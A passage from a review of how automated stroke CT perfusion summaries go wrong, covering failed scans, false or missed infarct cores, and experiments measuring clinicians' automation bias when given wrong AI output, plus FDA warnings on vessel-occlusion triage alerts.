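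Reading the contrast curves takes a little more practice. The scan should record 5 to 10 seconds before contrast arrives, so the software has a baseline, and continue until the contrast has mostly gone. If it stops early, it misses the late contrast, which reveals slow flow. Ashayeri Ahmadabad and colleagues looked at the curves of six patients whose blockages Rapid had missed. One scan had stopped too early, and the other five had recorded too little time before contrast arrived. Three of those five also had movement. Nearly all six patients had delayed tissue on the Tmax map, but the delay was between 4 and 6 seconds, too short for the summary to count.

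A weak heart produces low, broad curves because the contrast arrives slowly everywhere, and the software can wrongly classify the slow-filling tissue as dead. Zedde and colleagues describe a 62-year-old man with amyloidosis whose arterial curve had still not returned to its starting level after 50 seconds. A later MRI showed that part of the reported core had survived. They cite a study in which patients with poor heart function had about 2.5 times the odds of an overestimated core, although the confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 5.72. They advise treating the volumes as unreliable if the venous curve has not come back down by the end of the scan.

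Contrast from an earlier scan causes the opposite error. Copelan and colleagues, in *Recent Administration of Iodinated Contrast Renders Core Infarct Estimation Inaccurate*, found that Rapid was much more likely to underestimate the core in patients who had received contrast for a separate scan within the previous eight hours. If a patient has an angiogram at a rural hospital and reaches the thrombectomy centre two hours later, a perfusion scan there may show a falsely small core. The curves on the summary page don't show this, so the receiving team has to ask whether the patient has recently had contrast.

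Rapid sometimes prints a warning about the source data, and a reader should never dismiss it without opening the curves. The absence of a warning is less informative. *Robust Quantification of Affected Brain Volume from Computed Tomography Perfusion* cites cases in which the software accepted unsuitable scans and a radiologist had to correct the report.

### Core: dead tissue that was never dead

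A core should at least be anatomically possible. *Comparison of two computed tomography perfusion post-processing software to assess infarct volume* describes searching the maps for "infarcts" in bone and in the fluid-filled ventricles, and correcting them by hand. Checks like this are easy to skip, even in research. Kellner and Urbach noticed that for one patient in the comparison by Psychogios and colleagues, VEOcore's core exceeded Rapid's by about 2,131 mL, more than the volume of a whole brain. They estimate that without this patient, the average difference between the two packages would have been about 1.5 mL rather than 13 mL. Kellner and Urbach work in Freiburg, where VEOcore's maker is based, but the arithmetic supports their estimate.

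Plausible cores can also be false, and these are more dangerous because they can lead a team to withhold treatment. Zedde and colleagues describe a 63-year-old man who came to hospital with disturbed vision and dizziness, eight hours after he was last well. His plain CT was normal. The perfusion maps showed low, delayed blood flow in the left thalamus, deep in the brain, and slow passage of blood through part of the left occipital lobe. The summary coloured the thalamic area as core and showed no mismatch, which would normally mean that no tissue was left to save. But plain CT scans after 24 hours and three days showed no infarct.

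The angiogram showed a tight narrowing in one of the arteries to the back of the brain, which may explain why. Zedde and colleagues think the tissue had adapted to a long-standing shortage of blood, which a new event then temporarily worsened. Flow fell below the software's threshold, but the tissue survived. The man could not have an MRI, and a plain CT can miss an infarct of half a millilitre, so he may still have had a very small one.

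Another of their patients had a much larger false core. A 76-year-old arrived unable to speak or move the right side, with a severity score of 22 out of 42, and had a scan 90 minutes after onset. The angiogram showed an obstruction in a branch of the left middle cerebral artery, and most of the area beyond it met the criteria for core. The patient received neither the clot-dissolving drug nor a thrombectomy. The next day the score was 0 and the plain CT showed no infarct. Zedde and colleagues again suspect an old narrowing that collaterals had already grown around. If the artery reopened in time, it may instead have been a ghost core, which very early scans can produce.

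If the summary shows a large core but the next day's scan shows no infarct, the summary may have overestimated the core, but that clue comes too late for the treatment decision. When that decision is made, the useful clues are a short interval since onset, a normal plain CT and a narrowed artery.

The panel that repeats the calculation at lower thresholds can also help identify an overestimated core. Buoso and colleagues show a 61-year-old woman with a core of 40 mL at the usual 30% threshold and 0 mL at 20%. Most of the 94-year-old man's core remained at 20%, so it is much less likely to be an overestimate. However, the woman's plain CT already showed established damage, so a core that disappears at the stricter threshold can still be partly real.

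### Delayed tissue: false areas and missed infarcts

Errors in the delayed region are common but usually small. *Multicenter Volumetric Assessment of Artifactual Hypoperfusion Patterns using Automated CT Perfusion Imaging* (Siegler, Olsen and colleagues, 2019) examined Rapid's maps in 60 patients with a large vessel occlusion. In 26 of them (43%), part of the delayed region did not fit the symptoms or the blocked artery. The false part was typically 12 mL, or 8% of the region, though it reached 64% in one patient. Two readers agreed closely on how much was false. Removing it moved only one patient across the limit for the mismatch ratio, from 2.04 to 1.40. This step is therefore most useful when a patient is close to a limit.

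Some areas of low flow are real but are not strokes. After a large stroke in one hemisphere, the opposite half of the cerebellum often becomes less active and receives less blood, although its arteries are open. A reader who does not know this pattern could mistake it for a second stroke. Seizures can also alter flow. Buoso and colleagues describe an 83-year-old woman with confusion and involuntary movements of the right hand. Her summary was empty, but the full maps showed increased flow in the left parietal lobe, and a recording of her brain's electrical activity later confirmed seizure activity. The summary marks only low or late flow, so it could not have shown the increase.

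Summaries most often omit small infarcts. Zedde and colleagues describe a 26-year-old man who suddenly became drowsy, with weakness and clumsiness on the right side. Four hours after he was last well, his plain CT was normal and the mismatch report from syngo.via showed nothing. But the full maps showed a small round area in the left thalamus with low blood flow, low blood volume and late arrival of contrast. Its position fitted his symptoms, and an MRI a week later confirmed an infarct there. Given the empty summary and the patient's young age, a doctor could easily have ruled out a stroke while the patient was still within the 4.5-hour window for the clot-dissolving drug.

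The software misses such infarcts partly because packages smooth their maps and keep only fairly large groups of abnormal voxels, according to *Perfusion Status in Lacunar Stroke*. A typical recent infarct in the thalamus measures only about 0.5 mL. In the study that Zedde and colleagues cite for the detection rates given earlier, reading all the maps by eye raised detection of infarcts below the cortex from 5.9% to 42.4%, and specificity stayed above 80%. The study's patients appear to have been 106 people with symptoms of a small deep stroke, so its 56.1% detection rate for infarcts in the cortex does not apply to large vessel occlusions, where the software performs much better.

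A newer study, *CT Perfusion in lacunar stroke* (July 2026), had similar results. Among 68 patients with a small deep stroke, the summary map showed an abnormality in 3 and the map of mean transit time showed an abnormality in 27. Including every map added one more patient, which left 40 whose stroke did not appear on any map. Readers find more lesions when they know where to look. In *CT perfusion lesions are present in most MRI confirmed lacunar strokes*, readers found 58% of the lesions at first and 78% when they had the follow-up MRI beside them. Reading the maps by eye is worthwhile when the symptoms suggest a small stroke, but finding nothing does not rule one out.

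The back of the brain is harder still, because dense bone at the base of the skull disturbs the images and some scans do not reach low enough. Buoso and colleagues describe a 70-year-old man with sudden facial numbness and a drooping mouth, for whom Rapid reported 0 mL for both core and delayed tissue. MRI found one infarct in the left side of the cerebellum and another in the right hemisphere. The plain CT had already shown a faint dark area in the cerebellum. Additional perfusion maps seem to help less here than in deep infarcts. Zedde and colleagues advise doctors who suspect a blockage of the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, to decide from the examination and the angiogram, whatever the perfusion map shows.

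### Mismatch and collaterals: what the ratio hides

Two patients with the same mismatch ratio can have very different prospects. Buoso's 70-year-old and an 85-year-old woman in the same article both have a ratio of 3.9. Their collaterals can be compared using the hypoperfusion intensity ratio, which is the volume with a Tmax above 10 seconds divided by the volume above 6 seconds. It is 0.2 in the 70-year-old and 0.6 in the woman, since 49 of her 82 mL are severely delayed. Her ratio suggests that her collaterals are poor and her core will grow quickly, which could matter a great deal if the patient has to travel an hour for a thrombectomy. However, hers was the scan with a warning about data quality, and both of her ratios come from the same doubtful curves.

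The ratio means little if the patient has several strokes. Zedde and colleagues explain that software packages add up volumes by hemisphere rather than by artery. They describe a 56-year-old with new blockages in two arteries on the right and an older infarct on the left where blood flow had returned. The summary combined both right-sided strokes into one core and one mismatch. A thrombectomy in one artery can save only the tissue that artery supplies, so the team has to judge each territory from the maps.

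### What to do when the summary and the scan disagree

The first step is to ask whether the disagreement between the summary and the scan could change the treatment. Within 6 hours of onset it often cannot, because most candidates for thrombectomy qualify without perfusion volumes. Their treatment should not be delayed to work out why the core looks odd.

If the volumes matter, reprocessing the scan is often the quickest remedy. An operator can choose a better artery for the reference curve or remove false areas in bone and fluid. *Pictorial Review on Imaging Findings in Cerebral CTP* includes an example of a technical failure that manual processing corrected. But reprocessing cannot recover the missing end of a scan that stopped too early, and it may not be able to correct for severe movement.

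Repeating a failed scan is seldom the best option. In Nanjing, scanning and reconstruction took a median of 13 minutes, and Chu and colleagues note that the first dose of contrast would have to clear before a second attempt. It is better to treat the volumes from a failed scan as missing. A false core of 0 mL doesn't show how much tissue has died, so the team shouldn't enter it into the trial criteria.

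While someone reprocesses the scan, the doctor can read the full maps by eye, starting with Tmax or mean transit time, which are the most sensitive to small strokes. A real abnormality should follow the territory of the blocked artery and fit the symptoms. If it does not, the doctor should call a neuroradiologist or the thrombectomy specialist at this point. An expert can help more quickly if the doctor describes the contradiction, such as "the core is zero, but I can see an infarct on the plain CT", instead of reading out the volumes.

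MRI shows injured tissue more directly and is particularly useful for small infarcts and those at the back of the brain. It makes sense when the result would decide the treatment and a scanner is available. Many patients will not meet both conditions, and some cannot have an MRI. A patient with a normal MRI may still need treatment. Buoso and colleagues describe a 70-year-old woman with a drooping mouth and poor balance whose perfusion maps and MRI both showed no stroke. They think she had a brief blockage that cleared by itself, in which case she would still need treatment to prevent another.

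If doubt remains, the team can use the plain CT and the angiogram instead. The ASPECTS score from the plain CT gives a rough estimate of how much tissue has died, and the angiogram shows the collaterals. Good trial evidence supports selecting patients in the late window this way.

### Whether a large core should rule out thrombectomy

Even a correctly measured large core may be a poor reason to refuse thrombectomy. In the SELECT2 trial (Sarraj and colleagues, 2023), 20% of patients with large infarcts were independent 90 days after thrombectomy, compared with 7% of those who had only medical treatment. The TENSION trial also favoured thrombectomy. Most patients with large infarcts still died or remained disabled after thrombectomy, so a large core does predict a poor outcome, but it is a much weaker sign that thrombectomy won't help.

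The American Heart Association's guideline now recommends thrombectomy for selected patients up to 24 hours after onset, even with certain large cores, according to *New Stroke Guideline Expands Treatment Access and Adds First Pediatric Recommendations*. Guideline Central's pocket version of the current guideline, *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), also notes that the procedure benefits some patients with larger cores. A hospital that still refuses every late patient with a core above 70 mL is applying an entry criterion from 2018.

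MR CLEAN-LATE, a Dutch trial of 502 patients treated 6 to 24 hours after onset, required some collateral flow on the angiogram but set no perfusion limits, and thrombectomy improved outcomes. Olthuis, Pinckaers and colleagues (2025), in *CT Perfusion Imaging After Selection for Late-Window Endovascular Stroke Treatment*, then analysed the 313 patients who also had perfusion results. The effect of treatment varied with the volume of the penumbra, but not with the core volume or the mismatch ratio. With a penumbra of at least 120 mL, thrombectomy multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 6.9. With 72 mL or less, it roughly halved them, although the confidence interval (0.22 to 1.08) just included no effect.

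On this evidence, the 94-year-old's penumbra of 48 mL is a stronger argument against thrombectomy than his core of 88 mL. But Olthuis and colleagues did this analysis after the trial and had no perfusion results for over a third of the patients. Because the trial excluded patients with no collaterals, it probably included few with very large cores, so the trial cannot show that core volume never matters.

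The argument for excluding patients based on perfusion volumes is weaker in the first 6 hours. *Advances in CT perfusion imaging and selection in acute ischemic stroke*, a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, concludes that doing so saves no money and may lead to worse outcomes.

Some evidence does favor using perfusion imaging. Dhillon, Butt and colleagues (2022), in *Perfusion Imaging for Endovascular Thrombectomy in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, used a national registry to compare thrombectomy patients in England and Wales with and without perfusion imaging. Among 1,046 patients treated late, the 378 who had perfusion imaging left hospital with less disability, and their odds of a better outcome were 1.45 times as high after adjustment. Reopening the artery was also less often futile, with 54% of patients severely disabled or dead despite a successful procedure, compared with 60% without perfusion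 imaging. At discharge, 29% were independent, compared with 25%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results do not show that perfusion imaging improves outcomes for stroke patients as a whole. When Dhillon and colleagues looked only at hospitals that used both approaches, the difference in disability was no longer significant, so differences between hospitals may explain part of the original gap. The registry also had no information on plain CT findings or clot position, and it included only patients who had a thrombectomy. If doctors use perfusion imaging to turn away patients with a poor outlook, the average outcome among those they treat will improve even if some of those turned away would have benefited.

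## Experiments in which clinicians are given wrong AI output

Hospitals seldom record a doctor's first judgement, so researchers study automation bias in experiments. In these experiments, clinicians judge medical images using AI output, some of which the experimenters know to be wrong.

### The planted-error design

Ideally, every reader judges every case twice, once without the software's output and once with wrong output. Because the reader and the case stay the same, the output is the most likely reason for a changed answer. The two readings should be weeks apart so that readers forget the cases. Some readers should see the output in the first round and others in the second, because people improve with practice. Experimenters can invent the errors, which lets them control their size and frequency, or collect cases that real software got wrong.

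In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. On half of the scans, a commercial program called mdbrain had flagged something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. On the other half, it had flagged real aneurysms.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists to give each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps determine the patient's next steps. The radiologists saw suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system, but the system was simulated.

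In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in microscope images, first alone and two weeks later with a real model's prediction. The researchers had trained the model on only one of the study's three image collections, and it made substantial errors on about half of the images.

| | Kim and colleagues | Dratsch and colleagues | Rosbach and colleagues |
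|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 9 radiologists | 27 radiologists | 28 pathology experts |
| Cases | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong output | 10 of 20 scans | 12 of the last 40 mammograms | About half of the images |
| Steps to build trust | 5 correct examples beforehand | First 10 suggestions all correct | None reported |
| Unaided reading of the same cases | Yes, in varied order | None reported | Yes, always first |

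The mammography study's lack of an unaided reading is a serious weakness. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer experiment that included one. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI suggestions, and then with suggestions and heat maps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, an error small enough to look plausible.

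### Harmful switches and what to divide them by

In the pathology experiment, an estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. The 28 experts made 560 estimates with the model's help. In 67 of these, they switched sides of the 25% line to agree with the model. Switching made the estimate right 29 times and wrong 38 times, and the 38 are counted as harmful switches.

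Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of 7%, which lies within the 6 to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. But most of the 560 estimates could never have become harmful switches, because the model was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate that describes the experts' behaviour is:

harmful switch rate = harmful switches ÷ cases where the advice was wrong and the reader was right at first

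The paper does not give this denominator, although the data needed to calculate it have been published. Two hypothetical cases show how much it matters. If the model was on the wrong side of 25% for 5 of the 20 images, there would be 140 estimates with wrong advice. If the experts had been right at first in 100 of them, the harmful switch rate would be 38%. If the model was wrong on 10 images and the experts had been right at first in 200 of the 280 estimates, the rate would be 19%. A rate of 7% is therefore compatible with experts quite often switching from a right estimate to a wrong one when the model is wrong.

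Dividing by all cases also makes studies hard to compare. If the developers halved the number of wrong predictions, the 7% would fall to about 3.5% even if the experts were as easily misled as before. The all-case figure is still useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients are affected, provided its software is wrong about as often as the experiment's software.

The same problem weakens another of the paper's conclusions. Rosbach and colleagues write that the experts seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, because they accepted it only 67 times. Readers can't tell whether 67 is low without knowing how often the advice contradicted the experts.

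Some of the 38 switches may also have had nothing to do with the model. An expert who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 23% two weeks later, and no comparison group repeated the task without help. A radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reduces this problem by recording each participant's diagnosis before and after showing the AI's feedback on the same examination. However, people who have just committed to an answer may be more likely to keep it than a doctor who sees the software's answer first.

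Other studies use a measure that overstates the bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### Time pressure

The pathology experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images in each round. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 estimates with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it. With so few switches, the experiment could have missed a real effect of time pressure, such as an increase from 7% to 11%. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, based on a rough calculation that ignores repeated estimates by the same person.

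The mistakes seemed to be worse under time pressure. In the harmful switches, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias worse. But they did not test the difference statistically, and it could easily be due to chance, because each average comes from 19 estimates that varied widely.

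There is better evidence that people lean on the advice more when they are rushed. The researchers measured reliance across nearly all the estimates as:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Reliance is 0 if an expert ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. An expert who first says 40%, sees a prediction of 20% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. However, the formula ignores direction, so hasty, inconsistent estimates can look like reliance. If the same expert moved away from the advice, from 40% to 50%, their reliance would be 0.25, not 0. In a separate regression that accounts for direction, the weight on the model's prediction also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48.

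A stroke doctor in a hurry can read the summary on a phone and never open the scan. This is a source of error the pathologists did not have, because the image was always in front of them.

### Experience

The aneurysm study had three readers at each of three levels of experience. Each group gave 30 ratings of false alarms, on a scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". The least experienced readers, residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology, correctly chose "certainly not present" 19 times (63.3%) without the program and only 7 times (23.3%) with its marks. At least 12 of the 19 confident, correct ratings must therefore have changed. The pathology paper lacks a comparable fraction.

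These were not all wrong diagnoses. Some residents may have moved only to "likely not present", which Kim and colleagues still count as finding no aneurysm. The residents' specificity, the share of scans without an aneurysm that they correctly cleared, fell from 0.81 to 0.66, a difference that could be due to chance. But they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false alarms with the program, compared with 9 without it.

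Board-certified general radiologists gave the lowest rating 18 times without the marks and 14 times with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Very experienced neuroradiologists gave it 19 times in both conditions. That is encouraging, but three people are too few to show that neuroradiologists are unaffected by the marks.

A mammography study suggests that wrong AI suggestions mislead even experienced radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reports results for three groups with average experience of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years. The least experienced group chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for the middle group, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. On average, the most experienced radiologists misclassified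 more than half of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes these results as a fall in accuracy. However, the radiologists read different mammograms with correct and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap may come from harder cases. Correct suggestions also raised the higher figure. For example, if the least experienced readers would have scored 60% on both sets without AI, correct suggestions added about 20 points to the gap and wrong ones added 40. It is hard to believe that these readers would have scored only 20% without advice, so the wrong suggestions probably did some harm, but the study cannot show how much.

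Differences between the tasks may explain why experience protected readers more in one study than in the other. A neuroradiologist can often tell whether a flagged spot is a vessel loop by scrolling through the scan. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories depends more on judgement, so a plausible suggestion is harder to refute.

In pathology, more experienced participants also relied less on the model. Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step experience scale, from under 5 years to over 15. Only two of the 28 participants had less than 5 years of experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners. Experts who felt more confident while using the model relied on it more. This may be because confidence makes people careless, or because people feel more confident once they have agreed with the model.

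Some of the residents' extra MRI requests may not reflect a change of mind. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. An experiment that records only the recommendation cannot separate this defensive behaviour from automation bias.

### Gains from correct output

The three residents, whom false alarms misled most, also benefited most from the program. Each resident read scans containing 12 real aneurysms, for a total of 36 possible detections. They made about 25 of these without the program and all 36 with its marks. In this set of scans, the program led to about 11 more detections and 12 unnecessary MRI recommendations. All three groups also read faster with the program, and the average time per scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

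This trade-off would be worse in ordinary practice, where aneurysms are much rarer. With the 2% prevalence and the software accuracy that Kim and colleagues assume, only about one in ten flagged scans would contain a real aneurysm.

The model in the pathology experiment reduced the average error from about 14 to 12 percentage points. But when participants followed its advice and moved their estimates across the 25% line, 38 of the changes were harmful and 29 were helpful. Stroke software could likewise make core volume estimates more accurate on average, yet push more of the estimates near 70 mL to the wrong side of that limit than to the right side.

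The experts were partly able to tell good advice from bad. The model's prediction had a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of that difference would have appeared anyway, because an expert whose first estimate was unusually poor would probably have moved closer to the truth, and so to an accurate prediction, on a second try. Still, a weight of 0.30 means that bad advice had considerable influence.

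In the radiography study, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would raise accuracy overall if it was right more than 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the break-even point would be 42%. Most products on sale should easily exceed both thresholds. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and people who work with very reliable software may become more willing to follow it when it is wrong.

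*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reports a similar conclusion from an experiment with head CT. Radiologists, other doctors and trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding in 50 cases, reading each one without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations. The conclusion is plausible when the software is usually right, because readers then have many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The harmful switch rate could still be high in the few cases where the software is wrong.

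*Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (2026) tested a commercial product on plain head CT. With its help, readers detected more critical abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. Emergency clinicians became about as sensitive as radiologists, a large benefit for a hospital with no radiologist on site at night.

### What carries over to stroke

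No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given stroke doctors perfusion summaries with planted errors. The two head CT studies used a relevant scan but involved abnormalities that readers can see directly. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* tested a stroke product but mainly measured its overall effect on readers. The harmful switch rate in stroke is therefore unknown, and the evidence from other specialties needs adjusting in several ways.

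Wrong output was much more common in the experiments than it usually is in hospitals. The AI was wrong in 30 to 50% of cases, while perfusion processing failed in about 11% of scans in the two studies of failure rates described earlier. Readers who notice many errors should become more suspicious, so the experiments may underestimate how readily doctors follow software that has been right for months. But the correct examples at the start may have made readers trust the AI more than doctors trust real products. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted their tool when it conflicted with their first impression. Survey answers may differ from behavior on a night shift, but daily experience of false alarms does seem to reduce trust.

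The total harm depends on how often summaries are misleading and how often doctors follow the misleading ones. Suppose one summary in ten is misleading, and doctors who would otherwise have decided correctly follow 40% of those. Four patients in every hundred would then receive a wrong decision because of the summary. If half of all summaries were misleading, the same behaviour would affect 20 in a hundred.

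No patient was at risk in any of the three main experiments, which may have made readers less careful than usual. Kim and colleagues suspect that their readers were more careful than usual, because they were told to search for aneurysms and did not have a normal day's workload. It is difficult to say which effect is larger.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians in nine US states made decisions about treating acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate AI predictions made their decisions significantly less accurate, increasing both unnecessary and missed treatment. Withholding those predictions reduced the loss of accuracy, but the clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

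This matters for stroke because a missing alert is also a lack of output. The three main experiments provide little evidence on omission errors, and the aneurysm study did not test them, although many of the participating readers assumed that the program would rarely miss anything. Sánchez cites a small eye-tracking study in which, among cancers the AI had missed, breast-screening readers missed more with AI than without it.

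Sánchez also describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. In a stroke network, a neurologist may read a false core off a phone and report it to an emergency physician. The physician is then following a colleague's advice, and may not know that it is based on a summary nobody has checked.

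The form of the output is perhaps the most important difference, because a mark on an artery shows the reader where to look and a core volume of 85 mL does not. The experiment with tumour cell estimates is the closest match, because those are also numbers that people judge poorly by eye and then compare with a limit. The experts in that experiment gave the model's number almost as much weight as their own. If a doctor did the same after estimating a core of about 50 mL from the plain CT, a false reading of 100 mL would raise the estimate to about 75 mL, just above the DEFUSE 3 limit.

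Few doctors make their own estimate in millilitres, so they usually have no initial number to change. An experiment on stroke would need to record the treatment decision instead. Doctors could look at the plain CT and the angiogram, decide for or against thrombectomy, and then decide again after seeing a summary that is wrong because the patient's head moved or the scan stopped too early. If the source data were available throughout, the experimenters could also record which doctors opened them.

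## What is known about over-reliance on stroke software

Most studies of stroke software measure its accuracy or whether doctors perform better with it. To detect over-reliance, researchers would also have to report what doctors decided when the software was wrong. Few studies report this, but those on perfusion maps, vessel alerts and bleeding detection contain partial evidence.

### Perfusion maps

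Diestro, Fahed and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Uncertainty In Large Vessel Occlusion Ischemic Stroke (CULVO)*, tested how much perfusion maps change decisions about thrombectomy. They recruited 29 Canadian physicians who were stroke neurologists, specialists who perform thrombectomy, or both. The physicians judged 30 patients with a large vessel occlusion who had been scanned 6 to 24 hours after onset. Each patient appeared twice in the same survey, once with only the plain CT and angiogram and once with Rapid's maps and volumes added.

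The physicians did not know that the 60 cases were 30 patients, each shown twice. According to the study's protocol (2024), the researchers shuffled the cases, disabled the survey's back button and left perfusion scanning out of the invitation's title.

The physicians recommended thrombectomy in 513 of 870 judgements (59.0%) without the maps and 503 (57.8%) with them, but 186 individual decisions (21.4%) differed. With the maps, physicians switched away from thrombectomy 98 times and towards it 88 times. A hospital that monitored only its overall thrombectomy rate would have seen almost no effect.

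A useful test should influence decisions, so a changed decision is a sign of over-trust only if the map was wrong or the physician gave it too much weight. CULVO was not designed to show either. Diestro and colleagues excluded scans with artefacts, badly timed contrast or poor perfusion quality, which removed the most recognisable causes of false maps. They did not deliberately insert errors or compare the decisions with a correct answer or patient outcomes.

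Suppose a physician recommends thrombectomy from the plain CT and the angiogram, then decides against it after seeing a core of 110 mL on the perfusion map. The map may have revealed damage that was too faint to see on the plain CT. The physician may also have been misled by a ghost core, where the map overestimates the dead tissue, a possibility that Diestro and colleagues raise. Or the physician may have applied an old volume limit to a correct measurement. All three would count as the same change in the results.

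Some of the changes also had nothing to do with the maps, because physicians do not always make the same decision twice. In the study, 28 of the physicians repeated the whole survey at least three weeks later. Adding up each physician's agreement figures shows that they reversed themselves in 160 of 840 cases (19.0%) when they had no maps either time, and in 133 of 840 (15.8%) when they had maps both times. The average is 17.4%, so ordinary inconsistency could account for most of the 21.4%.

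The remaining 4 percentage points do not mean that the maps affected only 4% of decisions. Let p be the chance that a physician recommends thrombectomy for a particular patient without maps, and q the chance with maps. If each judgement is independent, then:

change rate when maps are added − average change rate when nothing is added = (p − q)²

For example, a physician with a 60% chance of recommending thrombectomy without maps and an 80% chance with them would reverse 48% of repeated decisions without maps and 32% with them, an average of 40%. Adding the maps would change the decision 44% of the time. That is only 4 points above the average, although the maps raised the physician's chance of recommending treatment by 20 points. CULVO's result would fit maps that typically shifted that chance by about 20 points in either direction, or maps that completely reversed 4% of decisions and did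 not affect the rest.

This estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 1 to 7 points even before accounting for the same people judging the same patients repeatedly. Two trials supporting thrombectomy for large cores also came out during the second round and may have changed some physicians' minds. That would exaggerate ordinary inconsistency and hide part of the maps' influence.

The rate of agreement between physicians is better evidence that they did not trust the software blindly. All 30 patients had a mismatch ratio of at least 1.8 and a penumbra of at least 15 mL, so the 70 mL core limit was the only perfusion criterion from DEFUSE 3 that could separate them. If the physicians had simply applied that limit to Rapid's estimate of the core, they would have agreed on almost every patient. Pairs of physicians agreed on average 77.1% of the time with the maps, so they evidently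 weighed the volumes against other things. Without the maps they agreed 73.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 21.4% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary practice because the researchers chose difficult patients. The median core was 82 mL, and a third of the patients had cores larger than 100 mL. The volunteers also came from hospitals that perform thrombectomy, so the results provide little evidence about emergency physicians at rural hospitals who rarely see perfusion maps.

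### Triage alerts

There is more direct concern about misuse of the software that looks for blocked arteries. In April 2022 the regulator wrote to health care providers in the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), saying that information from real-world use suggested some might not know what the software was for. It warned that using the software to make a diagnosis could lead to missed strokes, injury or death. The letter contains five recommendations, which amount to the following:

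- An alert only marks a suspected blockage, and an imaging physician still has to interpret the scan.
- A scan without an alert may still show a large vessel occlusion.
- The software can speed up work if staff use it to decide which scan to read first.
- Scans without an alert stay in the reading queue, and a physician should read them to the usual standard.
- Staff should know which arteries the software covers, and should check the labelling or ask the manufacturer if they are unsure.

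The letter shows that the FDA thought the problem serious enough to write to the whole country, but the agency did not say how many hospitals had misused the software, which products were involved or whether any patient had been harmed.

In July 2023 the FDA added to the letter a study that shows why the last recommendation matters. Kunst, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage*, examined consecutive stroke-alert angiograms at two hospitals that used different products. The manufacturer of the first hospital's product reported a sensitivity of 97% for the carotid inside the skull and the middle cerebral artery, but the product flagged 85.3% of blockages in the carotid and the main trunk of the middle cerebral artery. The second hospital's product did slightly better on these arteries than the 87.8%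 its manufacturer reported. At both hospitals, sensitivity fell steeply when the researchers included other arteries.

Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with Viz.ai's software at one large stroke centre (*Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*).

| Share of blockages that the software flagged | Scans | Carotid and main trunk | Plus first branches of the middle cerebral artery | Widest group of arteries tested |
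|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunst and colleagues, first hospital | 704 | 85.3% | 68.5% | 59.9% |
| Kunst and colleagues, second hospital | 642 | 90.7% | 76.4% | 59.4% |
| Sriwastwa and colleagues | 3,576 | 91% | 74% | 65% |

For their widest group, Kunst and colleagues included all the large arteries at the front and back of the brain, while Sriwastwa and colleagues included the large arteries at the front and medium-sized branches. Both teams used radiologists' reports as the correct answer, so they could not count a blockage that the radiologist had also missed. If doctors miss more blockages when there is no alert, this method would hide those cases.

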